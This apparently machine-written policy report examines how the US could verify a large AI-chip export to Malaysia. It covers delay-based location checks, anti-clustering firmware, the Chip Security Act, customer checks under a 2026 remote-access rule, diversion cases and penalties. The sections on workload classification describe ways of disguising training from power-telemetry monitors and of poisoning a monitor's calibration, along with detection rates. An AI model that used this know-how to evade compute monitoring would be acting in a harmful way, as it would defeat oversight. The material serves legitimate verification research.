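The delay check works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends a chip a random number and times the reply. Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometers between the server and the chip. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cautious official would allow 150 kilometers for each millisecond in case part of the route was by radio.

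Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from one of the company's chips after 5 milliseconds. Even on the cautious assumption, the chip can be no more than 750 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, and a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds, so the chip was not in Shenzhen when it replied.

Timing a chip's reply to one server doesn't prove that the chip is in the right building. A circle of 750 kilometers around Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand. Servers in several cities would narrow the area, and a server very close to the data center would narrow it further, but real networks add delays, so the method can't distinguish between two buildings on the same street. Officials would still need to visit the site to catch a sale to a neighboring company.

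Network congestion can make a chip that is where it should be look far away, because a slow reply could come from any distance up to the limit set by the delay. Repeating the test many times and keeping the fastest reply mostly solves this. A chip in Shenzhen can't look closer than it is, as long as the reply really comes from that chip, because its signal can't travel faster than light.

The main weak point is the protection of the chip's secret key. If somebody could copy the key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China. Independent experts should therefore try to break that protection before BIS relies on the check. The timing server must also be trustworthy, so one that belonged to the data center's owner would provide very little assurance.

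The delay check suits the example order because the United States mainly fears that the chips will go to China, which is far away. It would work less well for a data center near the Chinese border, such as one in northern Vietnam.

### Software against clustering

Alper and Nellis reported that the withdrawn March 2026 draft relied on another kind of software to keep small buyers' chips from joining a cluster. This software would limit what the chips could do wherever they were, so it would be most useful when location checks failed.

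Two designs seem possible. In the first, each chip would exchange data at high speed only with chips on an approved list, which it would identify by their secret keys. In the second, software would limit how fast data could leave a rack. Either way, officials would have to allow some clustering, because the 72 chips in a GB300 rack already work as one.

The second design works because training a model across many racks requires far more communication than answering customers' questions. Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), each stored in two bytes. The racks have to combine their changes to the parameters regularly, so each rack might send about two trillion bytes at a time. That takes about 27 minutes over a connection limited to 10 billion bits per second, but only about a second over the fast links normally used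 between racks. The limit would barely affect a chatbot, which sends mostly text.

Developers can partly get around such a limit by letting each rack work alone for longer before it shares its results. This makes training less efficient, but a determined government might accept that. The limit also doesn't stop a buyer from running a separate copy of a finished model on every rack.

How much officials could trust the software depends on where it runs. The owner of a server can usually replace an ordinary program on it. Firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, is harder to change if the chip accepts only versions signed by its maker. Even then, the owner has the hardware and can spend years looking for a flaw, and a single flaw might unlock every chip of the same model. BIS could reasonably rely on such software to discourage a commercial buyer from quietly combining several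 small orders, but it would be unwise to rely on it against the Chinese military.

The software would not help with the Malaysian company's order, because the company wants 500 racks that work together. If the owner split the order among 84 companies instead, the owner would have to defeat the software as well as hide who owned the companies.

### The Chip Security Act

No American law yet requires AI chips to have any of these protections. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require companies to track advanced AI processors to prevent smuggling, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

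The Chip Security Act covers more than devices built into chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, among them "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The secretary of commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a mechanism that allowed "reliable verification" of whether chips had been diverted. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips could satisfy the act.

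These options differ greatly in strength. An attestation would give officials what they already have, a company's statement that its chips are where they should be. A signed reply from each chip, timed by an independent server, would be new evidence. The act's value therefore depends mostly on which option Commerce chooses.

Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move suspicious equipment before the auditors arrived. The sampling arithmetic supports her, since auditors have almost no chance of finding substitutes if the operator can prepare. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without a change to the bill, because periodic inspections can also be unannounced.

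In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment. But its announcement two weeks later gave Foster's account some support, because a company can't easily claim that location software is impossible while requiring its customers to use it. The software might not withstand a skilled attacker, though, so the association may still be right to call the requirements "untested".

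The bill moved quickly in late 2026, after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other export control bills to the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the text included new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. The Business Times, in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), expected Congress to pass the defense bill within days.

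If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the March version's one-year deadline, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. The Malaysian company might receive all its racks before then. The March wording covers chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a country, so it apparently would not apply to racks that had already arrived and stayed in place.

Even without the act, BIS can make the Malaysian licence conditional on location software, a full list of serial numbers and unannounced inspections. It would have the most leverage before the first rack ships, when the company would have to accept the conditions or go without the chips.

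## Checking who uses the computing power

Even if inspectors find all 500 racks in the Malaysian data center and every chip is genuine, a company in Shanghai could still be using the chips. It would rent them from the operator, send its data and programs over the internet, and download the finished AI model.

Chinese companies have had a strong reason to rent computing power since 2022, when the United States barred them from importing advanced chips. Mustaffa (2026) writes in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that these companies reportedly turned to data centers in Southeast Asia, where operators could legally run such chips.

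### Why renting was not an export

The 2009 and 2014 opinions that left cloud computing outside the EAR matched how BIS treated remote use generally, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. BIS counted sending software abroad, or letting someone abroad download it, as an export. It did not count letting foreign customers use a program on a company's server, as long as they received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

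That reasoning suits an accounting program better than AI training, because a customer who rents 10,000 chips for a month can keep the model it trains, which may be worth more to it than the chips. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from using remote arrangements in other countries to get around its existing restrictions.

BIS attached the new control to the chips themselves rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. As a result, a data center's choice of customers can now determine whether anyone may supply it with hardware.

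### The November 2026 control, step by step

Section 744.24 of the EAR requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The data center can be anywhere in the world. The same rule applies to anyone who reexports the chips or transfers them within a country. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

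As Morrison Foerster describes it, the control covers chips used in such a data center, whoever uses those particular chips. If the Malaysian company already supplied a Shanghai laboratory with 20 million TPP from older racks, the exporter would apparently need a licence under this section even for new racks that only Malaysian customers would use.

The test is the exporter's *knowledge* at the time of the sale, in the same broad sense as for red flags. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires both exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. If the Malaysian company's sales team works from Shenzhen, the server maker in Texas should ask who that company's customers are.

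The control covers access that a data center provides "directly or indirectly". A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as a Chinese customer, and so does a Shanghai company that rents through an independent reseller in Singapore. A start-up headquartered in Singapore with no Chinese parent does not count, even if its founders are Chinese. Operators must also add up the computing power they supply from linked data centers, so moving some customers to a connected building does not lower the total.

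Customers can change after the chips arrive. Suppose the company fills its data center with Malaysian and Japanese customers, then agrees a year later to supply a Shanghai laboratory with computing power from 1,000 chips. The company now needs a licence under section 744.24, even though no hardware moves. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the party holding the chips took no part in the original purchase. This part of the rule matters most for the example order, because the company needs a licence for its initial purchase anyway.

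BIS exempted *commercial recommender systems*, which choose the products or videos that an app shows each user, because it did not think they posed the same security threat. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. A Chinese online retailer could rent 5,000 chips to recommend products, but if it used 300 of them to train a language model, the operator would need a licence and might not notice the change.

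Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS's ordinary licensing procedure can take 90 days, so an operator that applies in January might still be waiting when the deadline passes. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier services are contestable.

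### Two hundred chips out of 36,000

Twelve million TPP equals 200 GB300-class chips. That is fewer than three of the company's 500 racks, or about 0.6 percent of its chips. If Chinese customers rented a tenth of the data center, they would have 3,600 chips, 18 times the threshold.

At the chip speed assumed earlier, 200 chips would need about 16 years for a training run of 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore much lower than BIS would need just to stop Chinese companies from training the most advanced models. It makes more sense as a limit on running those models.

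Operators may have trouble telling whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. When BIS introduced the rule, it referred to computing power supplied to "companies" in one passage and to "an entity" in another. Twenty unrelated Chinese companies could rent 4,000 chips between them if each had its own allowance, but only 200 if they shared one. A careful operator would add the customers together, since Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate. Companies can ask BIS to clarify this before the comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

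TPP also measures speed, not total work. A customer who rents 200 chips for a year gets about as much computing as one who rents all 36,000 for two days, but only the two-day customer exceeds the threshold.

### What an operator can see

The operator signs the contracts, sends the bills and runs the network, so it knows more about its customers than any official does. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed adapting the checks that banks make on their customers. A customer would give its company name, proof of incorporation and a general description of why it needed the computing power. The operator would investigate anyone to whom the customer sublet the chips. It would also recheck the customer if it used much more computing power than its project required, or seemed to be training a model after saying it would only run one.

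Volume is the easiest of these to check because the operator already measures it for billing. Ownership and payment take more work, but the operator can ask for company records and see which bank account the money comes from.

A customer acting for somebody else is much harder to detect. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of the blacklisted company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data center for the Chinese company Alibaba. A data center operator that checked only where its customer was registered would have found a Malaysian company.

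Mustaffa reports that after the blacklisting, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed firms. Operators can easily check customers against seven names, but the people behind a listed firm can register a new company.

Operators could also look for customers with no product that needs so many chips, bills paid by an unrelated company, or engineers who log in from China. Customers can hide where their engineers are by routing the connection through Singapore. Login times don't help distinguish engineers in China from those in Malaysia either, because Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur are in the same time zone.

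A customer can also rent 200 chips from each of 20 unrelated operators, each of which sees only its own share. The 2023 proposal suggested that providers share information to catch this kind of splitting while protecting customers' privacy. Otherwise, an official who wanted the total would have to collect records from all 20.

Even a diligent operator may not be able to tell what a private workload is for. An operator that runs an AI model itself can see both the model and the questions customers send it. But large customers often rent whole servers and install their own software. The operator then knows that 500 chips were busy all week, but not whether they were used to improve a translation app or to look for weaknesses in a power company's network.

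### Who, how much and for what

Officials have to establish who the customer is, how much computing power it uses and what it computes. The table shows what officials can learn from each source of evidence.

| Evidence | Who the customer is | How much power it uses | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government assurance | Ownership records that the government can demand | Reports that it can require from operators | Only what operators tell it |
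| Customer check | Registered owners and the payer, but often not a hidden client | How much the customer expects to use | What the customer says it will do |
| Audit of usage logs | Which accounts used the chips | Chips and hours for each account, if the logs are complete | Rough clues, such as how many chips worked together |
| Workload classification | Nothing | Whether the monitored chips were busy | Whether it is probably training, but not what the model is for |

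The value of a government assurance depends on the government's power to get the records. Malaysia does not seem to have that power yet. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister said he could not see which law he would use to investigate companies that buy GPUs for their own data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His government is considering a law to monitor data centers, and wants companies that plan to build data centers to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs. That information would help officials count chips but would not identify the customers, so an assurance for the example order should also require Malaysia to collect customer and usage records.

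An audit of usage logs gives the best evidence of how much computing power customers use, but the operator keeps the logs and could leave a customer out. Auditors can check the logs against the electricity meter. Suppose the logs show customers using 20,000 chips at full power one night. On the earlier assumptions, the racks holding those chips would draw about 38 megawatts. If the meter for the racks reads 60 megawatts, idle chips might explain some of the difference, but the operator should have to account for the rest.

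Auditors should also be wary of treating each account as a separate customer. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise assuming that one actor may be coordinating workloads that seem to come from many cloud customers. That actor could split a large job into parts that run at the same time or one after another. Matching start times, shared data or a common payer could reveal that the accounts are linked.

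### Telling training from other work

*Workload classification* means working out what a chip is doing from physical signs such as its power draw, without reading the customer's data. It works because training includes steps that running a finished model does not. A chip running a model calculates forward through it from the input to the answer. In training, the chip also works backward to find how each parameter contributed to the errors, then updates the parameters. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

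Rahman and Tajdari collected, once a second, nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They used 1,404 runs on nine GPU models to build a classifier that told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of methods for disguising training and improved the classifier in response. Its average accuracy against families it had not been trained on was 92.2 percent. It did worst against disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, catching 43 to 87 percent of them. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, which is encouraging because training an advanced model takes more than one chip.

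A server's operator controls the software that reports these readings. The Malaysian company can still use them to check its own customers, but if BIS suspects the company, it can't trust readings that the company could falsify. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the chips would need tamper-resistant readings, signed with a key built into the hardware, and a way to verify the monitoring software.

An outside sensor avoids much of this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on.

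They also recorded 680 samples of training in four disguises and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. In the fourth, the training updated only a small part of a model and hid those updates among ordinary questions and answers. The classifier caught 48 to 88 percent of those samples, and at least 98 percent when the researchers added a rule that detected the brief dip in power during an update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an evader would need more chips or more time.

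Both studies taught a classifier to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded an operator's declared work and built a monitor that raised an alarm at anything else. The monitor also used a current sensor on one H200. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

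If each of the 36,000 chips at the Malaysian site had its own monitor, and each monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 4,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is unreliable because it comes from a single alarm, but even a tenth as many would overwhelm the inspectors. Officials could ignore isolated alarms and respond when hundreds of connected chips triggered them together, as would probably happen during a large training run.

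An operator could also sabotage the recording of its declared work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely, without raising more alarms on declared work. Running ordinary training as a test would not have exposed the fault, because the monitor still caught undisguised training. Inspectors would need to control what the chips run during the recording.

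Both sensor studies used a single H200, so officials would have to repeat the tests on a rack of 72 GB300-class chips before relying on the method. They also should not use the precision of a chip's numbers to judge whether it is training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers than running a model does.

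Even a perfect classifier would not show whether an operator was complying with section 744.24. BIS restricts running models for Chinese customers as well as training them, so a monitor that looked only for training would miss much of what the rule covers. It would also flag a Chinese retailer for training an exempt recommender system. Classification is more useful for checking a narrower promise. For example, BIS could license the operator to let a Chinese customer run finished models on 1,000 chips but not train models, and a monitor could then check for training.

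### Objections from operators and governments

For operators, losing customers could cost far more than checking them. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules. The former manager said operators may have arranged large electricity supplies in advance and reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. Samuel Tan, who heads a property consultancy, said projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply could struggle to raise money. Malaysia has a lot at stake because data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026.

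American officials could reply that the rule is meant to reduce this business, and that operators can still apply for a licence, serve Chinese customers below the threshold and host recommender systems. Industry sources told Mustaffa that the effects would be uneven, because some Malaysian data centers host social media and online shopping services. An operator with fewer than 200 GB300-class chips and no links to other sites can't exceed the threshold, which should spare the smallest companies much of the cost.

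That reply does not justify leaving the rules unclear. Malaysia asked Washington to clarify the licence requirements and how they affect data center services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). If BIS explained how to add up customers' use, banks could judge projects more easily, and Chinese companies would gain no extra computing power.

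Privacy is a concern for customers who have nothing to do with China. A hospital that rents chips from the Malaysian company would not want inspectors to see patient records, and a drug company would not want them to see its research. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their readings show only the physical effects of the work, not the data or the model.

That is mostly convincing for a sensor that takes one reading a second, but less so for one that takes ten million. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of AI models. Their own classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, so an inspection agreement could limit sensors to that lower rate and require inspectors to delete the recordings once the classifier had processed them.

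Usage logs raise a different privacy problem because they contain customers' names. Inspectors can find out whether Chinese companies use more than 12 million TPP without seeing every customer's name. An independent auditor could examine all the accounts and give BIS only the totals and the names of customers whose ownership it could not establish.

The sovereignty objection is that the United States is regulating a service that a Malaysian company sells to a Chinese one on Malaysian soil. The rule also affects Malaysia's relations with China, a major investor. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved about RM38 billion of investment from China, compared with RM60 billion from the United States. The Malaysian government has nevertheless told operators to comply, and its trade ministry said it would not let others use the country to get around export controls.

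The United States replies that it can set conditions on the sale of its own technology, and that buyers who dislike them can refuse the chips. This is a good answer for the 500 racks, because the company knows the conditions before it buys. It is weaker for chips that a Malaysian company bought before November 2026, when it could rent them to Chinese customers without a licence.

Malaysia could meet part of the objection by putting customer checks into its own law. Malaysian inspectors would then collect the records, and Malaysian courts would hear operators' complaints. BIS would still need enough access to confirm that the inspectors were doing their job, perhaps by choosing a few data centers each year and repeating the audits there with the inspectors.

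## When a promise is broken

Officials can't respond to a breach until someone notices it. In the two largest cases since 2024, companies in Southeast Asia had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI hardware before the United States blacklisted or charged anyone.

### How diversion comes to light

The U.S. Department of Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to its *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A chipmaker's records help officials work out how many chips a buyer received, but not where they went afterwards.

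Trade records sometimes fill that gap. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organization, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. At the price assumed for the example order, the average shipment's value would buy about five GB300-class chips, so no size tier would have required a full review of them. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so its method mostly finds smugglers who described their cargo accurately. It thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher.

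Journalists and other outsiders have looked at less obvious evidence. According to Crypto News Navigator, a Chinese company that shared Megaspeed's branding advertised jobs near Shanghai working on restricted Nvidia chips.

Employees could be quicker than any of these. Moving and disguising 50 racks takes drivers, warehouse workers and bookkeepers, and any of them could report it. If BIS paid informants 1 percent of the value of diverted goods, a worker who reported all 50 racks would receive $2 million, which is probably more than a smuggler would pay for silence.

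### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023. Tom's Hardware traces it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that, by Bloomberg's count, Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. That is more than twice the assumed price of the example order.

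Company records did not clearly show who ran the business. Liang found that Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, yet American agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. A reporter who visited the registered address of Megaspeed's parent company found an interior design firm there.

The most serious allegation against Megaspeed is that it used subsidiaries to funnel hundreds of thousands of processors to China. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays Politico's report of this allegation and a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed arranged nearly $12 billion in chip orders for Chinese companies. Whether those orders broke American rules depends on who owned the chips and where they went, because renting out chips in Malaysia was generally legal until November 2026.

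The US government has not publicly established that any diversion took place. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed because of a "significant risk" that it was or would become involved in diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule contains no finding that diversion had happened. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but the joint statement of November 16 announced no charges. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance.

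The case became a political crisis in November 2026, when news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American authorities suspect of being a Chinese spy. China calls the accusation "groundless". Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. Commerce announced the remote-access rule four days later and blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on November 23, the day Nvidia reinstated him, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

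Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the Megaspeed scandal, although BIS did not name Megaspeed as the reason for it. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that by December 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had agreed to testify to the committee and prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness.

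The United States blacklisted the company at least 22 months after opening an investigation and 17 months after American agents had visited it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 13 that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had favored the listing for months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If he is right, the last part of the delay came from disagreement in Washington rather than a lack of evidence. The joint statement did not give a good reason for the wait, though Commerce might have had one, since a public listing can warn suspects.

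A size tier would probably have brought Megaspeed to officials' attention in 2023 if they had added up the purchases of its affiliates in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They would have seen a new buyer with recent Chinese roots and plans to spend billions, which should have prompted hard questions. But they could still have approved the sales. Nvidia knew Megaspeed well and, according to Tom's Hardware, responded to the first allegations by denying that the company had ties to China.

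An assurance from Singapore would have added less, because Singapore helped the American inspectors without one and is investigating possible breaches of its own law. Three of the seven blacklisted companies are in Malaysia, whose trade ministry saw no clear evidence of violations in late 2025. An assurance requiring Malaysia to keep import records might have given the ministry something to check.

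### The New York server case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as the end user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

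The manufacturer's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, held up shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that Liaw and a manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang Chang, worked to remove the holds, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had room for the servers.

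Prosecutors allege that the group then filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, showed them to the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, and prepared some of them again for a Commerce Department post-shipment check in December.

The third defendant, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027, more than two years after the largest shipments prosecutors have described. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

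A government size tier would have been useful here by putting the decision outside the company. Liaw could allegedly get his colleagues' holds removed, but he could not have removed a hold by BIS. Company-1 also bought everything from one manufacturer, so officials could easily have added up its orders. They might still have believed the false leases. To detect them, officials would have had to ask the landlord and the electricity company, as a careful reviewer of any large order should.

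An assurance from Company-1's government would have worked only if customs officers had used it. The servers allegedly left the country in unmarked boxes, and an officer with a list of companies that were not allowed to export AI servers would have had a reason to open them.

Singapore's experience suggests that one cooperative government is often not enough. In March 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had arrived from the United States. It traced the servers to Malaysia but did not know their final destination, according to Fortune (2025). Taiwan has also brought a case without waiting for an American conviction. In August 2026, its prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). An assurance for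 the example order would be stronger if Malaysia and Singapore agreed to share their customs records with each other as well as with BIS.

### Penalties for companies

If the Malaysian company sold some of its racks to a buyer in China, the United States could respond in several ways.

| Response | What the company or its managers could lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break export controls | Suspects abroad may never appear in court |
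| Civil fine | Up to twice the value of the transaction | Hard to collect from a company with no American assets |
| Entity List | Nearly all new American goods, software and technology | The company keeps its chips, and its owners can start another company |
| Temporary export ban | American exports, at short notice | Ends unless BIS renews it |
| Suspended deliveries | The chips it is still waiting for | Useless after the last delivery |

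The Entity List entries for Megaspeed require a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS also considers any transaction with a listed company a red flag, so banks and suppliers may avoid dealing with one even where it is legal.

Prosecution does more to deter individuals, because a manager can leave a bankrupt company but would still have to serve a prison sentence. But prosecution is slow, and a manager in Kuala Lumpur may think extradition is unlikely.

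Suspending deliveries is the fastest response and needs the least proof. BIS can pause a shipment if it has a reasonable doubt about where the last one went.

### Penalties for countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the November 2026 rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export status. It said it might also blacklist the foreign companies and individuals involved and temporarily ban exports to them.

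These threats would affect countries differently. A lower status would hurt the United Arab Emirates, which joined group A:5 in July 2026 and could lose access to much more than chips. Malaysia is not in that group and already needs a licence for advanced chips, so the equivalent threat would be stricter review, perhaps with a presumption of refusal.

Import restrictions would put far more pressure on Malaysia, but threatening them over one company's breach is no more believable than threatening to halt all chip exports. They would hurt businesses that have no control over the breach, such as a furniture maker in Johor that can't stop a data center from selling its racks.

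A threat also works better if the government facing it knows how to avoid the penalty. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If Malaysian officials don't know what put their country on the list, they can only guess what would get it removed. BIS could tell them privately which shipments worried it and what improvement it wanted.

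### Leverage after delivery

Once chips have reached China, the United States has almost no way to get them back. It can still put pressure on the company that let them be diverted, because that company usually has other chips and wants to buy more.

Withholding **spare parts** gives slow leverage. If 3 percent of the company's 36,000 chips failed each year, as assumed earlier, and it could not replace any, it would still have about 32,900 working chips after three years. Losing access to replacement pumps and network switches might hurt the company sooner, because one faulty part can stop a whole rack.

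Ending **software support** would have a similar effect. Existing chips would keep running on their current software, but the operator would miss security fixes and improvements. A bank that rents chips from the operator might leave over this, while a customer that only wanted cheap computing power might not care.

**Expiring permissions** can be legal or technical. A legal approval with an end date, such as G42's, stops new shipments when it lapses but leaves installed chips running. A technical permission could also restrict installed chips. For example, chips could slow down unless they received a signed renewal from the chipmaker every 90 days. This is the only measure listed here that could affect chips already in China, if the smugglers failed to defeat it. It would also create a serious risk for honest customers, because an error or a political quarrel could slow down a hospital's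 systems, and many buyers would refuse chips that Washington could disable.

For most large orders, the best leverage is the threat of withholding future deliveries. Chips improve quickly, so an operator that can't buy the next generation will lose customers to one that can.

### Sending the order in instalments

BIS can create this leverage within a single order. Suppose the Texas server maker sends the Malaysian company's 36,000 chips in four instalments of 9,000 (125 racks). Officials vet the company before the first instalment, and check before each later one that all the earlier chips are still there.

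| Deliveries completed | Chips exposed | Chips still withheld | Time the delivered chips need for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,000 | 27,000 | 129 days |
| Two | 18,000 | 18,000 | 64 days |
| Three | 27,000 | 9,000 | 43 days |
| Four, or everything at once | 36,000 | 0 | 32 days |

If the company turns out to be a front and sells everything it receives, the United States loses 9,000 chips instead of 36,000. A smaller first instalment would reduce the loss further.

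At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the 27,000 chips that BIS holds back after the first delivery would earn an honest operator about $710 million a year. A front company does not care about that rent, so delivering in instalments limits the damage it can do but does not deter it.

Each check has to be hard to cheat. At the assumed price, one instalment costs $500 million, about the value of the servers that the New York defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks. A dishonest buyer could therefore sell a whole instalment before the next check and fill the building with replicas. BIS should require the earlier chips to be installed, running and able to prove their identity electronically before it releases more chips.

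Instalments cost the buyer money. Suppose the building is ready on the first day and each check, including the decision, takes 30 days. The second instalment arrives 30 days late, the third 60 and the fourth 90. The lost time is:

9,000 × (30 + 60 + 90) = 1.62 million chip-days

At $3 an hour, the company loses about $117 million in rent. But it pays for three-quarters of its chips later, which saves it about $20 million at 8 percent interest. The net cost is about $97 million, or 5 percent of the price of the order.

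If each check took 90 days, the lost rent would rise to about $350 million and the company would have good reason to complain, so BIS should commit to a deadline. The checks would cost much less if the site received its power in stages. Each instalment needs about 22 megawatts, and if the utility connects that much every month, the racks could not have started earlier even without the checks.

Once the company has received the last of its 36,000 chips, BIS has nothing left to withhold from this order, and a patient cheat would wait until then. Officials could require a deposit that the company forfeits if chips go missing. They could also make its next order depend on regular checks of these chips.

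### Whether Washington would punish an ally

None of these penalties works if the other side expects Washington not to use them. A government that hosts American forces or has promised large investments has reason to expect that. Washington has been lenient even with companies from a rival country. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies it had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Punishing the UAE, which has helped the United States in a war, would presumably be harder still.

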